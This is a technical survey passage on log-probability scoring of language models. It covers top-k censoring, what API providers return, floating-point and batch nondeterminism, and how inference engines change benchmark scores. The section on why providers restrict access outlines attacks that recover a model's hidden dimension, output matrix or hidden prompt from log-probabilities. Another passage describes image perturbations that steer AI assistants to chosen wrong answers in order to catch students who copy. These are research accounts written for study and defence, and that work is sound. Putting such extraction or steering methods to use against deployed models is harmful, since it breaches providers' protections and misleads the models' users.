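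The lowest returned value never overstates the gap between A and D. However, it varies between responses, so the filled-in score for D can change between two contexts even if D's real probability is the same in both. A fixed floor avoids this, but it can rank the missing token above one that was returned. For example, if the model is almost certain of its first choice, the twentieth token may have a log-probability of −13, which is below a floor of −11.5. The evaluator can prevent this by using the lower of the floor and the lowest returned value. It seems best to report the result twice, once with D set to the lowest returned value and once with D set to a probability of zero, because D's real probability has to lie between them.

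Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that censoring does little harm to the scoring of one-token answers. They asked three models that can read images to rate answers from 1 to 5, and used the log-probabilities of the five digits to predict a range for the human rating. Two of the models ran locally with full access. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned only the top 20 tokens, and a digit was missing in fewer than 0.5% of its responses. Changing the floor used for missing digits to −9 or −15 had no measurable effect, though with so few missing, the floor had little chance to matter. Gemini's ranges were the narrowest of the three, averaging 2.85 points, compared with 3.05 and 3.13 for the local models.

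In that study, each model wrote an analysis before its rating, so the log-probabilities of the rating digits depend on that analysis. The researchers also had to locate the rating digit, because an analysis may contain other digits in phrases such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". They searched for "Score:" first and used fallback rules if it was absent. They checked 300 responses by hand and found no errors.

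### Why long completions don't survive

Longer completions have a more basic problem than censoring. The list returned at the second position is conditioned on the first token the model generated. If the evaluator wants to score "in the ACT." and the model starts with "Canberra", the second list gives log-probabilities for tokens that follow "Canberra", so it can't be used to score the second token of "in the ACT."

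Some interfaces let the evaluator supply the beginning of the assistant's reply. The evaluator can then add one more token of the completion with each request and ask for log-probabilities for the next token. This recovers teacher forcing, but a 20-token completion takes 20 requests. With a 1,000-token context, those requests contain about 20,000 input tokens in total, whereas a single request for prompt log-probabilities would contain 1,020.

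Every token also has to be in the top k. If each token of a 100-token text has a 98% chance of being in the top 20, the chance that none is missing is only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). The missing tokens are the least probable ones, which contribute the most to the total. Filling in −8 for a token whose log-probability is −14 raises the total by 6 nats, far more than many score differences that evaluators interpret.

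A censored total can still be enough to rank two completions if only one of them has missing tokens. For example, completion A might have every token in the lists and total −40, while B totals −55 with each missing token set to its upper limit. A must then score higher, because B's real total can't be higher than −55. If both have missing tokens, the ranking can't be determined unless some other limit applies.

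### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

An evaluator who can't score a supplied completion can instead ask the model about it and score the first token of the reply. Liao and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose interface returned top-k log-probabilities but couldn't score a supplied completion. Other closed endpoints they tested either rejected the request for log-probabilities or returned no usable values.

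They chose 120 targets from their audit of open-weight models. Half had high scores for the influence of unauthorised evidence, and half had low ones. For each target, they showed the GPT model the full context, asked whether it supported the proposed action, and computed log P(yes) − log P(no). They then removed the unauthorised evidence and measured how far this margin moved in either direction. If the question captures the same influence as the original audit, the margin should move more for the high-scoring targets.

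| Model | Mean change, low-scoring targets | Mean change, high-scoring targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.98 nats | 3.69 nats |
| GPT-4o | 1.45 nats | 1.41 nats |

The results are for the two most reliable of three prompt wordings. GPT-4o-mini separated the two groups, but GPT-4o didn't. With the third wording, "yes" or "no" was missing from the returned tokens in five cases for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers excluded those cases. Excluding them is simple but can bias a result, since a token is most likely to be missing when the model assigns nearly all the probability to the other answer or isn't answering the question.

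Liao and colleagues say that this proxy isn't equivalent to their main audit. It didn't replace the probability of the target text or the 256 scores per target used to show how pieces of evidence interact. A model may also say in its answer that the context supports an email address, yet be unlikely to write that address. Hu and Levy similarly found that asking a model about its predictions gives different results from measuring them.

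The result for GPT-4o is hard to interpret. The yes-or-no question could be a poor substitute for direct scores, or GPT-4o could be sensitive to different targets from the open-weight models used to choose them. A separate test on two open-weight models is more informative because both methods were possible. Across 60 targets, the influence of unauthorised evidence calculated from direct scores had a correlation with the influence calculated from yes-or-no answers of 0.73 for Qwen3-30B and 0.76 for Mistral-24B. These correlations are strong enough to find groups of likely problem cases, but too weak for the answers to replace individual scores.

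### Sampled text alone

If the interface returns only text, the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. For a completion with probability p, the standard error of its estimated log-probability after n samples is roughly √((1 − p) / (n × p)). The cost therefore rises steeply as the completion becomes less probable:

| Log-probability | Probability | Samples expected before it appears once | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 nats |
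|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | about 3 | about 170 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | about 150 | about 15,000 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 | about 2.2 million |
| −30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ |

A total log-probability of −30 nats isn't unusual. A ten-token completion reaches it if each token has a log-probability of −3, or a probability of about 5%. To see this completion once, the evaluator would need to generate about 10¹⁴ tokens. This would cost more than a billion dollars at $12 per million output tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

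If an interface lets the evaluator supply the start of the reply, far fewer samples are needed, because the evaluator can estimate each token's probability separately, given the tokens before it. For the same ten-token completion, about 19,000 one-token samples at each position, or 190,000 in total, would give the summed log-probability a standard error of 0.1 nats. That is still a lot of sampling for one completion, and a single token with a very low probability can make the estimate impractical again.

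If a completion never appears in the samples, the evaluator gets only an upper limit on its probability, as with a token missing from a top-k list. After 1,000 samples without a hit, the probability is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence, which is a log-probability below about −5.8 nats. The evaluator can't rank two completions if neither appears.

The samples also depend on the sampler's settings. A temperature of 0.7 widens a one-nat margin between two single-token answers to 1.43 nats, which raises the preferred answer's share of their combined probability from 0.73 to 0.81. The counts match the model's own probabilities only when the temperature is 1 and the sampler discards no tokens.

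Sampling works well when the possible answers are few, short and fairly probable. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the images in homework questions so that AI assistants would choose a particular wrong answer letter. Students who copied from an assistant would then reproduce its errors. They designed the changes on open models, where they could compute the letter's log-probability directly. For closed assistants such as Claude Opus 4.8, they estimated its probability from repeated queries.

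They then used a cautious lower limit instead of the observed frequency, because overestimating the probability could make the detector unreliable. The two can differ a lot in small samples. If an assistant gives the chosen letter in 16 of 20 queries, the observed frequency is 0.80, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.60.

### What providers return

OpenAI's older completions interface had an option called `echo`, which returned the prompt along with the generated text. Evaluators could score any text they supplied by combining `echo` with a request for log-probabilities and asking for no new tokens, and the evaluation harness scored GPT-3 this way. In 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting `echo` and log-probabilities together for its newer completions model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer teacher forcing for their chat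 models. Fireworks AI was the only host of open-weight models they found that offered it reliably, and even there they lost 39 of 5,000 prompts to failed checks or missing log-probabilities.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues surveyed the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. They sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and asked for a single token, and 710 replied. When they repeated the request with log-probabilities switched on, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23% of those that had replied. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 log-probabilities per position, xAI returned 8, and the other providers that returned any gave 20. The survey tested only generated tokens, so it doesn't show how many endpoints could score a supplied completion.

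Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, describes a tool for reading model outputs alongside their token probabilities and lists the services that supply the data. Together with the other reports, it gives this picture:

| Provider | Reported access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | top-k for some models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (Chauvin and colleagues, Berry); no teacher forcing for chat models (Landesberg and Narayan) |
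| Anthropic | absent from Berry's list of services with log-probabilities; no teacher forcing (Landesberg and Narayan) |
| Google | top-k for Gemini 2.0 and later (Berry), with 20 per position for Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kumar and colleagues); no teacher forcing (Landesberg and Narayan) |
| xAI | 8 per position for all models available on OpenRouter in 2025 (Chauvin and colleagues) |
| Fireworks AI | 5 per position through OpenRouter (Chauvin and colleagues); teacher forcing on its own interface (Landesberg and Narayan) |
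| Together | log-probabilities for selected models reached through Hugging Face (Berry) |

These are reports from users, and they don't fully agree. Berry says that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini return log-probabilities through OpenRouter, but the 2025 survey also got them from Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The survey is better evidence for its date because it tested every endpoint it could reach, though OpenRouter may have changed since. Support can also differ between models from one provider. OpenAI supports log-probabilities for GPT-4o but not for every model it serves, so the cybersecurity comparison had to test GPT-5.4 by generation alone.

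Access can also change without much warning. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because their one-token requests began failing. An evaluator could still read a one-letter answer from the first position, but would have to pay for 15 more tokens. It makes sense to test the exact endpoint with one request for top-k log-probabilities and one for prompt log-probabilities before designing an evaluation around it.

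### Why providers restrict access

Log-probabilities can reveal information that a provider wants to keep secret. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector, usually with a few thousand entries, by a large fixed matrix. There may be more than 100,000 logits, but they can vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has entries. Researchers who collect enough outputs can therefore work out the vector's length and recover much of the matrix. Chauvin and colleagues cite Finlayson et al. (2024) and Carlini et al. (2024) for such attacks, and Morris et al. (2023) for recovering a hidden prompt from log-probabilities.

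Carlini et al. reported that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack, but the attack doesn't explain every restriction. OpenAI had limited `echo` before the paper appeared, and any link between that limit and the attack is only inferred. Providers may also want to stop competitors from training models on their log-probabilities, which contain more information per request than text does. This motive is plausible, but it is also inferred from commercial incentives.

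## How computer arithmetic changes the scores

Even an evaluator who runs the model on their own machine can score the same completion twice and get slightly different totals, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

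Real computers keep more digits, but their sums still depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In the Thinking Machines Lab blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A language model computes each logit as a sum of several thousand products, and the layers before it consist mostly of similar sums. Adding the numbers in a different order in any layer can change the logit's last digits. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because those settings affect only sampling.

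### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The number of digits is fixed, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size:

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
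| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

Many models run in BF16, which takes half the memory of FP32 and covers the same range of sizes but keeps fewer digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it starts with 0.0016 and 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

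Rounding can also make two answers tie or widen the margin between them. Suppose the exact logits for answers A and B are 20.05 and 19.95. The nearest BF16 values are 19.875, 20 and 20.125, so both logits become 20. If the exact logits are instead 20.06 and 20.07, A rounds down to 20 and B up to 20.125, which turns a margin of 0.01 nats into one of 0.125.

The log-softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits, so the margin between two one-token answers stays a multiple of 0.125 when both logits are between 16 and 32. The two-way preference can therefore be 0.500, 0.531 or 0.562, but nothing in between. Software usually computes the log-softmax in FP32 and returns many decimal places, but these can't restore the precision lost when the logits were rounded.

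Providers rarely say which format they use, but an evaluator can infer it from the log-probabilities. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) describes a method that uses 20 log-probabilities from a single position. Each is a logit minus the same unknown constant, so the method searches for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 into values that BF16 can represent. BF16 has only 65,536 values, so a computer can check every candidate in milliseconds. A match is evidence of BF16 because 20 FP32 logits would almost never all be BF16 values by chance.

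The method detected FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Scores from some commercial endpoints therefore have coarse steps, and the newer OpenAI models had coarser logits than the older ones. The method identifies only the format of the logits, so the rest of the model may use another. The steps can be smaller than 0.125. In one of the worked examples, the highest logit is 2.125, and BF16 values of that size are 0.016 apart.

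### Why the score depends on other people's requests

A computer that always adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result, so rounding alone doesn't explain why repeated runs differ. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues also attribute that order to how the GPU schedules its parallel work.

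Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. When its researchers repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. They say that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. They blame the size of the batch, in five steps:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a GPU processes many together more efficiently than one by one.
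2. For each operation, the server runs a small GPU program called a kernel. In a large batch, every core has results of its own to compute, and it adds up each sum from beginning to end.
3. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do. The kernel may then split each sum into parts, give them to different cores, and add up the partial sums.
4. The split changes the order of the additions, and with it the last digits of the result. Later layers carry the change forward to the logits.
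5. The number of other requests varies from moment to moment, so the same request can get different log-probabilities each time.

Other users' text doesn't leak into the request. If the server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would return the same results, but a single user can't arrange that. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this account well, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware and didn't rely on randomness within a run.

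The order of addition can also change within a single request. Attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, adds up their contributions in blocks. With 32 tokens to a block, 128 tokens fill four blocks. But if the server kept 80 of them from an earlier request and handles those separately from the 48 new ones, it needs five blocks, three for the first group and two for the second. Fixed completions usually share a context with several others, and the server may compute that context for the first completion and reuse it for the rest. Competing completions are then scored with slightly different arithmetic.

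Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on generated text by giving the large open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in eight. With kernels that do the arithmetic in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

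The log-probabilities probably varied before the 103rd token as well. Under greedy decoding, such changes alter the output only when they are large enough to make a different token the most likely one, but an evaluator who reads the scores can see them at every position.

### GPU types, several GPUs and experts

GPU types differ in their instructions and number of cores, so the software often uses different kernels on them and adds numbers in a different order. The choice of kernel can matter on a single GPU too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the implementation of attention within one inference engine (the software that runs the model), and the generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

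Large models often run on several GPUs through *tensor parallelism*. Each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of each sum, and the GPUs then add their parts. Going from two GPUs to four splits each sum into four parts instead of two, which changes the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, an ICML 2026 paper, points out that kernels designed to remove the effect of batch size don't solve this problem. A score computed on four GPUs may therefore differ from one computed on eight, even if each machine reproduces its own score exactly.

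In a *mixture-of-experts* model, rounding can also change which parts of the network process a token. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest router scores. Suppose the router picks two experts, and the second and third have scores of 1.500 and 1.499. A rounding change of 0.002 can then replace the second expert with the third, and the token's log-probability could change by much more than the rounding change. The kernels for experts can also depend on how many tokens the server is processing. *Detent* (2026), which describes a faster way to make results independent of the batch, reports that SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, tunes its expert kernels separately for 18 different token counts.

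### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues measured the effects of batch size and hardware on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. They used vLLM, another widely used open-source engine, with two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. That makes 12 configurations. The models answered questions from five mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding, so differences between configurations came from arithmetic and not from sampling. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, were as follows:

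| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, in points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on MATH500, in points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500 problems with differing texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average token at which the texts split on MATH500 | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. The paper's main text gives 2.2% instead of 5.8% as the share of texts that differ under FP32, but both figures are far below the BF16 share.

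These accuracies are for generated answers, so they are weak evidence about fixed completions. A more relevant measure is the standard deviation of the top token's probability before the texts split, which averaged about 0.002 to 0.006 in BF16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in FP16. It was usually six to eight times as large in BF16, which is close to what one would expect, since FP16's three extra mantissa bits make the gaps between adjacent numbers eight times smaller.

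Yuan and colleagues also report the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs split. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The margin between them shrank from 0.125 nats to almost zero. That change is the size of one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so the flip seems to come from a single rounding step in one or both logits.

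The effects of individual settings were less clear. Results mostly varied more on four L40S GPUs than on two, but on A100s the reverse was often true. Results also varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs in almost every comparison. Larger batches tended to give slightly less variation, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to less accumulation of rounding error. But they measured variation by keeping the batch size fixed and changing the GPUs, so their comparison doesn't show how much a score changes when the batch size does.

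In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested how token probabilities change when a prompt runs alongside different prompts on one GPU. They put ten exam questions into batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions, and compared token probabilities up to the point where the outputs diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The results were similar for all four models and all the hardware they tried, including Huawei's Ascend 910 and three Nvidia GPUs.

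That pattern holds for probabilities but only partly for log-probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one of them has probability p, and rounding changes the margin between their logits by a small amount e. The probability then changes by about p × (1 − p) × e, and the log-probability by about (1 − p) × e. For an e of 0.02 nats:

| Probability of the token | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
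|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

Rounding error barely changes a token's probability when that probability is near 0 or 1. The log-probability is also stable near 1, but near 0 it shifts by the full rounding error. In a fluent completion, most of the error in the total therefore comes from the few improbable tokens. Yuan and colleagues measured only the top token in text the model generated itself. Completions written by an evaluator contain more improbable tokens, so their figures may understate the error in scoring fixed completions.

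Users of commercial endpoints noticed varying scores fairly early. In *Possible bug?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had text-davinci-003, an older model, score the fixed prompt "Is this a bug?" with the `echo` option and no new tokens. Two calls returned these values:

| | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | −4.2748 | −1.3748 | −3.6292 | −0.9772 | −10.2560 |
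| Second call | −4.2752 | −1.3745 | −3.6267 | −0.9760 | −10.2524 |

The totals differ by less than 0.004 nats. These differences are much smaller than the largest BF16 steps, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's models of that period had FP32 logits. A second user put two copies of the prompt "Today is" into one request and got two different log-probabilities for " a". In ten calls to an older model, babbage, the first call returned one set of values and the other nine all returned another. The user suspected that OpenAI was running several versions of the model, but different batch sizes would produce the same pattern. Such variation now seems normal, since Chauvin and colleagues describe log-probabilities from providers as usually non-deterministic.

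### What happens to a fixed completion

When a model generates text, changing one token changes the context for every later token. The eight replies that continued with "New York City" had a different context than the other replies from the 103rd token on. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 runs on AIME'24, this effect made the reasoning model's response lengths vary, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

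With teacher forcing, the later tokens stay the same, so each error remains a small change in one term of the sum. How large the total error gets depends on whether the errors cancel. An error of 0.01 nats per token is a reasonable round figure, because a standard deviation of 0.004 for a token with probability 0.8 corresponds to 0.005 nats. It adds up as follows:

| Tokens in the completion | Total if the errors are independent | Total if every error is +0.01 |
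|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 4 |

Independent errors vary in sign and partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the completion's length, while the total error from a constant bias grows in proportion to the length. Changes in batch size probably produce errors closer to the independent case, although positions in the same text can have some errors in common because they share a context. A change of number format is more likely to produce a bias, because it changes the same weights in the same way every time.

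A bias of 0.01 nats on every token cancels when we subtract the scores of two completions of equal length, but it changes the margin by one nat if one completion has 400 tokens and the other 300. Independent errors of 0.01 nats per token are too small to explain the 1.2-nat error suggested by one reading of Landesberg and Narayan's clone test. They would have to be 0.06 nats per token.

An error in the totals changes the choice only if it is larger than the margin and in the opposite direction. Few items have margins that small, and their number can be estimated. Let f(0) be the density of margins at zero, which is the share of items per nat of margin close to a tie, and let d be the change in the margin between two runs. If a change of size |d| pushes the margins upwards, only items between −|d| and 0 flip, and they make up about f(0) × |d| of the total. Averaging over the possible changes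 gives

expected share of flips ≈ f(0) × E|d|

where E|d| is the average size of the change. Suppose f(0) is 0.2 per nat, so that 2% of the items have margins between −0.05 and 0.05. If d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, its average size is 0.016, and the expected share is 0.0032, or about 3 items in 1,000.

Accuracy usually changes by less than this, because some flips turn wrong answers into right ones. For comparison, the sampling error of an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so rounding is a minor problem for overall accuracy on short answers. It matters more when an evaluator wants to reproduce every choice, or compares two nearly identical models on the same questions, since a few flips may account for the whole difference between them.

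Long completions have larger errors, but usually larger margins too. If two 400-token responses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats each, the error in the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.28 nats. If the margins have a standard deviation of 10 nats around zero, their density at zero, f(0), is 0.04. With a normally distributed margin error, about 9 items in 1,000 would flip.

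The estimate also assumes that margins can take any value, which isn't true of one-letter answers with BF16 logits. If all margins are multiples of 0.125 and f(0) would otherwise be 0.2, about 2.5% of the items end in an exact tie. That is around eight times the share of flips in the first example. If the software breaks ties by always taking the first option, the model will appear to have a slight preference for A.

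### Remedies and their cost

An evaluator with their own machine can often reproduce scores exactly without changing the software's arithmetic. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same requests in the same batches give the same results, apart from a few unusual kernels. In scoring, the evaluator knows every request in advance, so they can keep the order and batches the same between runs. The hardware and software versions must also match.

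A server that accepts requests as they arrive can't fix its batches this way, but it can use *batch-invariant kernels*, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, this means fixing the size of the parts that the earlier tokens are split into, instead of the number of parts. Without a fixed size, a server might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and into a different number of parts in another. With a fixed size of 256, it always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

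SGLang added a deterministic mode in September 2025. The launch post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), describes tests that ran the same prompts through Qwen3-8B 50 times in different batches. In the hardest test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one text per prompt.

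Other researchers keep the fast kernels and control the shape of the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch's dimensions, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes, so the engine always performs the same calculation. CoRun relies on its kernels giving a request the same result at every position in the batch, as most matrix-multiplication software does.

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run. The order of the additions can still vary, but the gaps between FP32 numbers are 65,536 times smaller than in BF16, so the resulting differences nearly vanish. They also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and it kept the share of texts that differed below 3.4%.

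The reported costs come from different models and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels for vLLM (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short replies |
| SGLang's deterministic mode at launch (LMSYS) | 34% slower on average with two of the three attention implementations |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode (*BlockLock*) | more than twice the normal latency |
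| Fixed batch dimensions in vLLM (*BlockLock*) | 5.4% to 6.9% higher latency |
| Padding to fixed shapes (*CoRun*) | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference |
| Full FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | about twice the memory and time of BF16 |

Almost all of these measurements are for generating text. Scoring takes only one pass, so its slowdown could be quite different. On a shared server, the slowdown can also affect users who don't need reproducible results. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Commercial providers are therefore unlikely to turn on deterministic modes by default.

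Both vLLM and SGLang offered a deterministic mode in 2026, but users have to turn it on:

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
| Hardware or attention software | recent Nvidia GPUs, some AMD and Intel ones | FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 or Triton |
| Mixture-of-experts models | tested on several, including DeepSeek-V3 | documentation includes Qwen3-30B-A3B |
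| Stated limits | still in beta; a few unusual layer sizes don't work across several GPUs | FlashInfer can't reuse shared contexts in this mode |

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* promises output that doesn't depend on the batch size or the order of requests. When several GPUs share a model, the mode makes them add their partial sums in a fixed order. SGLang describes its own mode as fully deterministic. At launch it supported only models without experts, and only one or two GPUs gave deterministic results.

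These promises may not hold for scoring. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the way the engine divides long prompts, and the reuse of earlier contexts, and found mismatched logits in both modes. The paper presents a competing system, which creates an incentive to find such faults, but its result doesn't contradict LMSYS's tests. LMSYS counted distinct output texts, and a small change in a logit usually leaves the text unchanged. An evaluator who needs identical log-probabilities should compare them directly, for example by scoring one completion alone, then in a batch of 32, then with a reused context.

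Scores that are identical across runs can still contain rounding errors. If BF16 rounds logits of 20.05 and 19.95 to the same value, a deterministic mode reproduces that tie on every run. FP32 would recover the 0.1-nat margin, but an evaluator studying a product that runs in BF16 may want the BF16 score, because the product's answers come from those rounded logits.

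## How serving software changes the scores

Two inference engines can load the same weights, receive the same prompt and return different scores. Part of the difference comes from rounding, because each engine has its own kernels. The rest comes from settings that change what the engine computes. An engine might add a token to the prompt, lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, or adjust log-probabilities for sampling before it returns them. An evaluator who knows about such a setting can usually switch it off. Rounding differences tend to be smaller but harder to remove, because they come from the optimisations that make an engine fast.

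### Five engines with the same weights

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the choice of engine changes benchmark results. They ran five open models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face transformers, a common research library, as the reference. They kept everything else as constant as they could, using one H100 GPU, FP16 weights, one request at a time, greedy decoding, and a chat template that they applied before sending the text to the engine. They averaged each result over 12 random seeds.

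The four benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score among the six programs, in points:

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
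| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The largest gap was 16.60 points, from 78.47% on transformers to 61.87% on Ollama. The gap was 17.21 points on a different GPU and 16.30 at a temperature of 0.7, so neither the hardware nor greedy decoding explains it. The GPQA gaps look large partly because the test has only 198 questions, each worth about half a point.

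Comparing accuracy misses some of the changed answers. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's final answers on Ollama differed from those on transformers for 27.37% of the questions. If r is the share that went from right to wrong and w the share that went from wrong to right, then r − w, the drop in accuracy, is 16.60 points, and r + w is at most 27.37. So w is at most 5.4 points, and most of the changes that affected accuracy made answers worse. Noise alone would have changed answers in both directions about equally often.

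The five models ranked in the same order as they did on transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model scored 35.86% and Qwen3 4B scored 35.35%, a difference of one question. On transformers, Qwen3 4B led by 35.86% to 33.33%.

### Which settings caused the gaps

Pape and colleagues then changed one feature at a time and measured GSM8K accuracy again. The changes in points were:

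| Change | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the added beginning-of-sequence token | Ollama | +8.34 | +7.35 |
| Remove the added beginning-of-sequence token | LMDeploy | not tested | +4.70 |
| Switch off the default repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.67 | +11.67 |
| Switch off prefix caching | four engines | −1.06 to +0.46 | −0.47 to +0.46 |
| Switch off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.15 | 0 to +0.15 |

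The settings in the first three rows change the calculation itself. Ollama and LMDeploy automatically put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the prompt. The researchers had already applied a chat template that uses this token, so the engines probably added a second one. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This penalty seems especially harmful in mathematics, where a worked solution has to repeat numbers and symbols.

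Fixing both Ollama defaults together probably gains less than the sum of the two separate gains. Adding both gains to the DeepSeek model's 61.87% would give 80.89%, more than the 78.47% it scored on transformers.

*Prefix caching* is an optimisation that reuses earlier work when several requests start with the same text. CUDA graphs, another optimisation, let the GPU replay a recorded series of operations. Switching them off raised or lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about a point or less. On GPQA, accuracy changed by up to 3.54 points, or seven questions. Some individual answers changed even where accuracy stayed the same.

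LMDeploy also breaks ties differently from PyTorch, the library beneath transformers. When two tokens have the same FP16 logit, PyTorch always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel threads happen to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA accuracy by 3.54 points. An evaluator can detect and report a tie by reading the log-probabilities of the answer letters, but not from the generated letter alone.

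Pape and colleagues also looked for a single layer where the rounding differences arise, but found that small differences from the engines' kernels built up through the whole model.

### How much of this applies to fixed completions

These benchmark results are all for generated answers, where one changed token can change everything after it. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's responses were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on transformers. A fixed completion can't change this way. An extra beginning-of-sequence token still affects its score, because it changes the context. The repetition penalty affects the score only if the engine applies it before computing the log-probabilities it returns.

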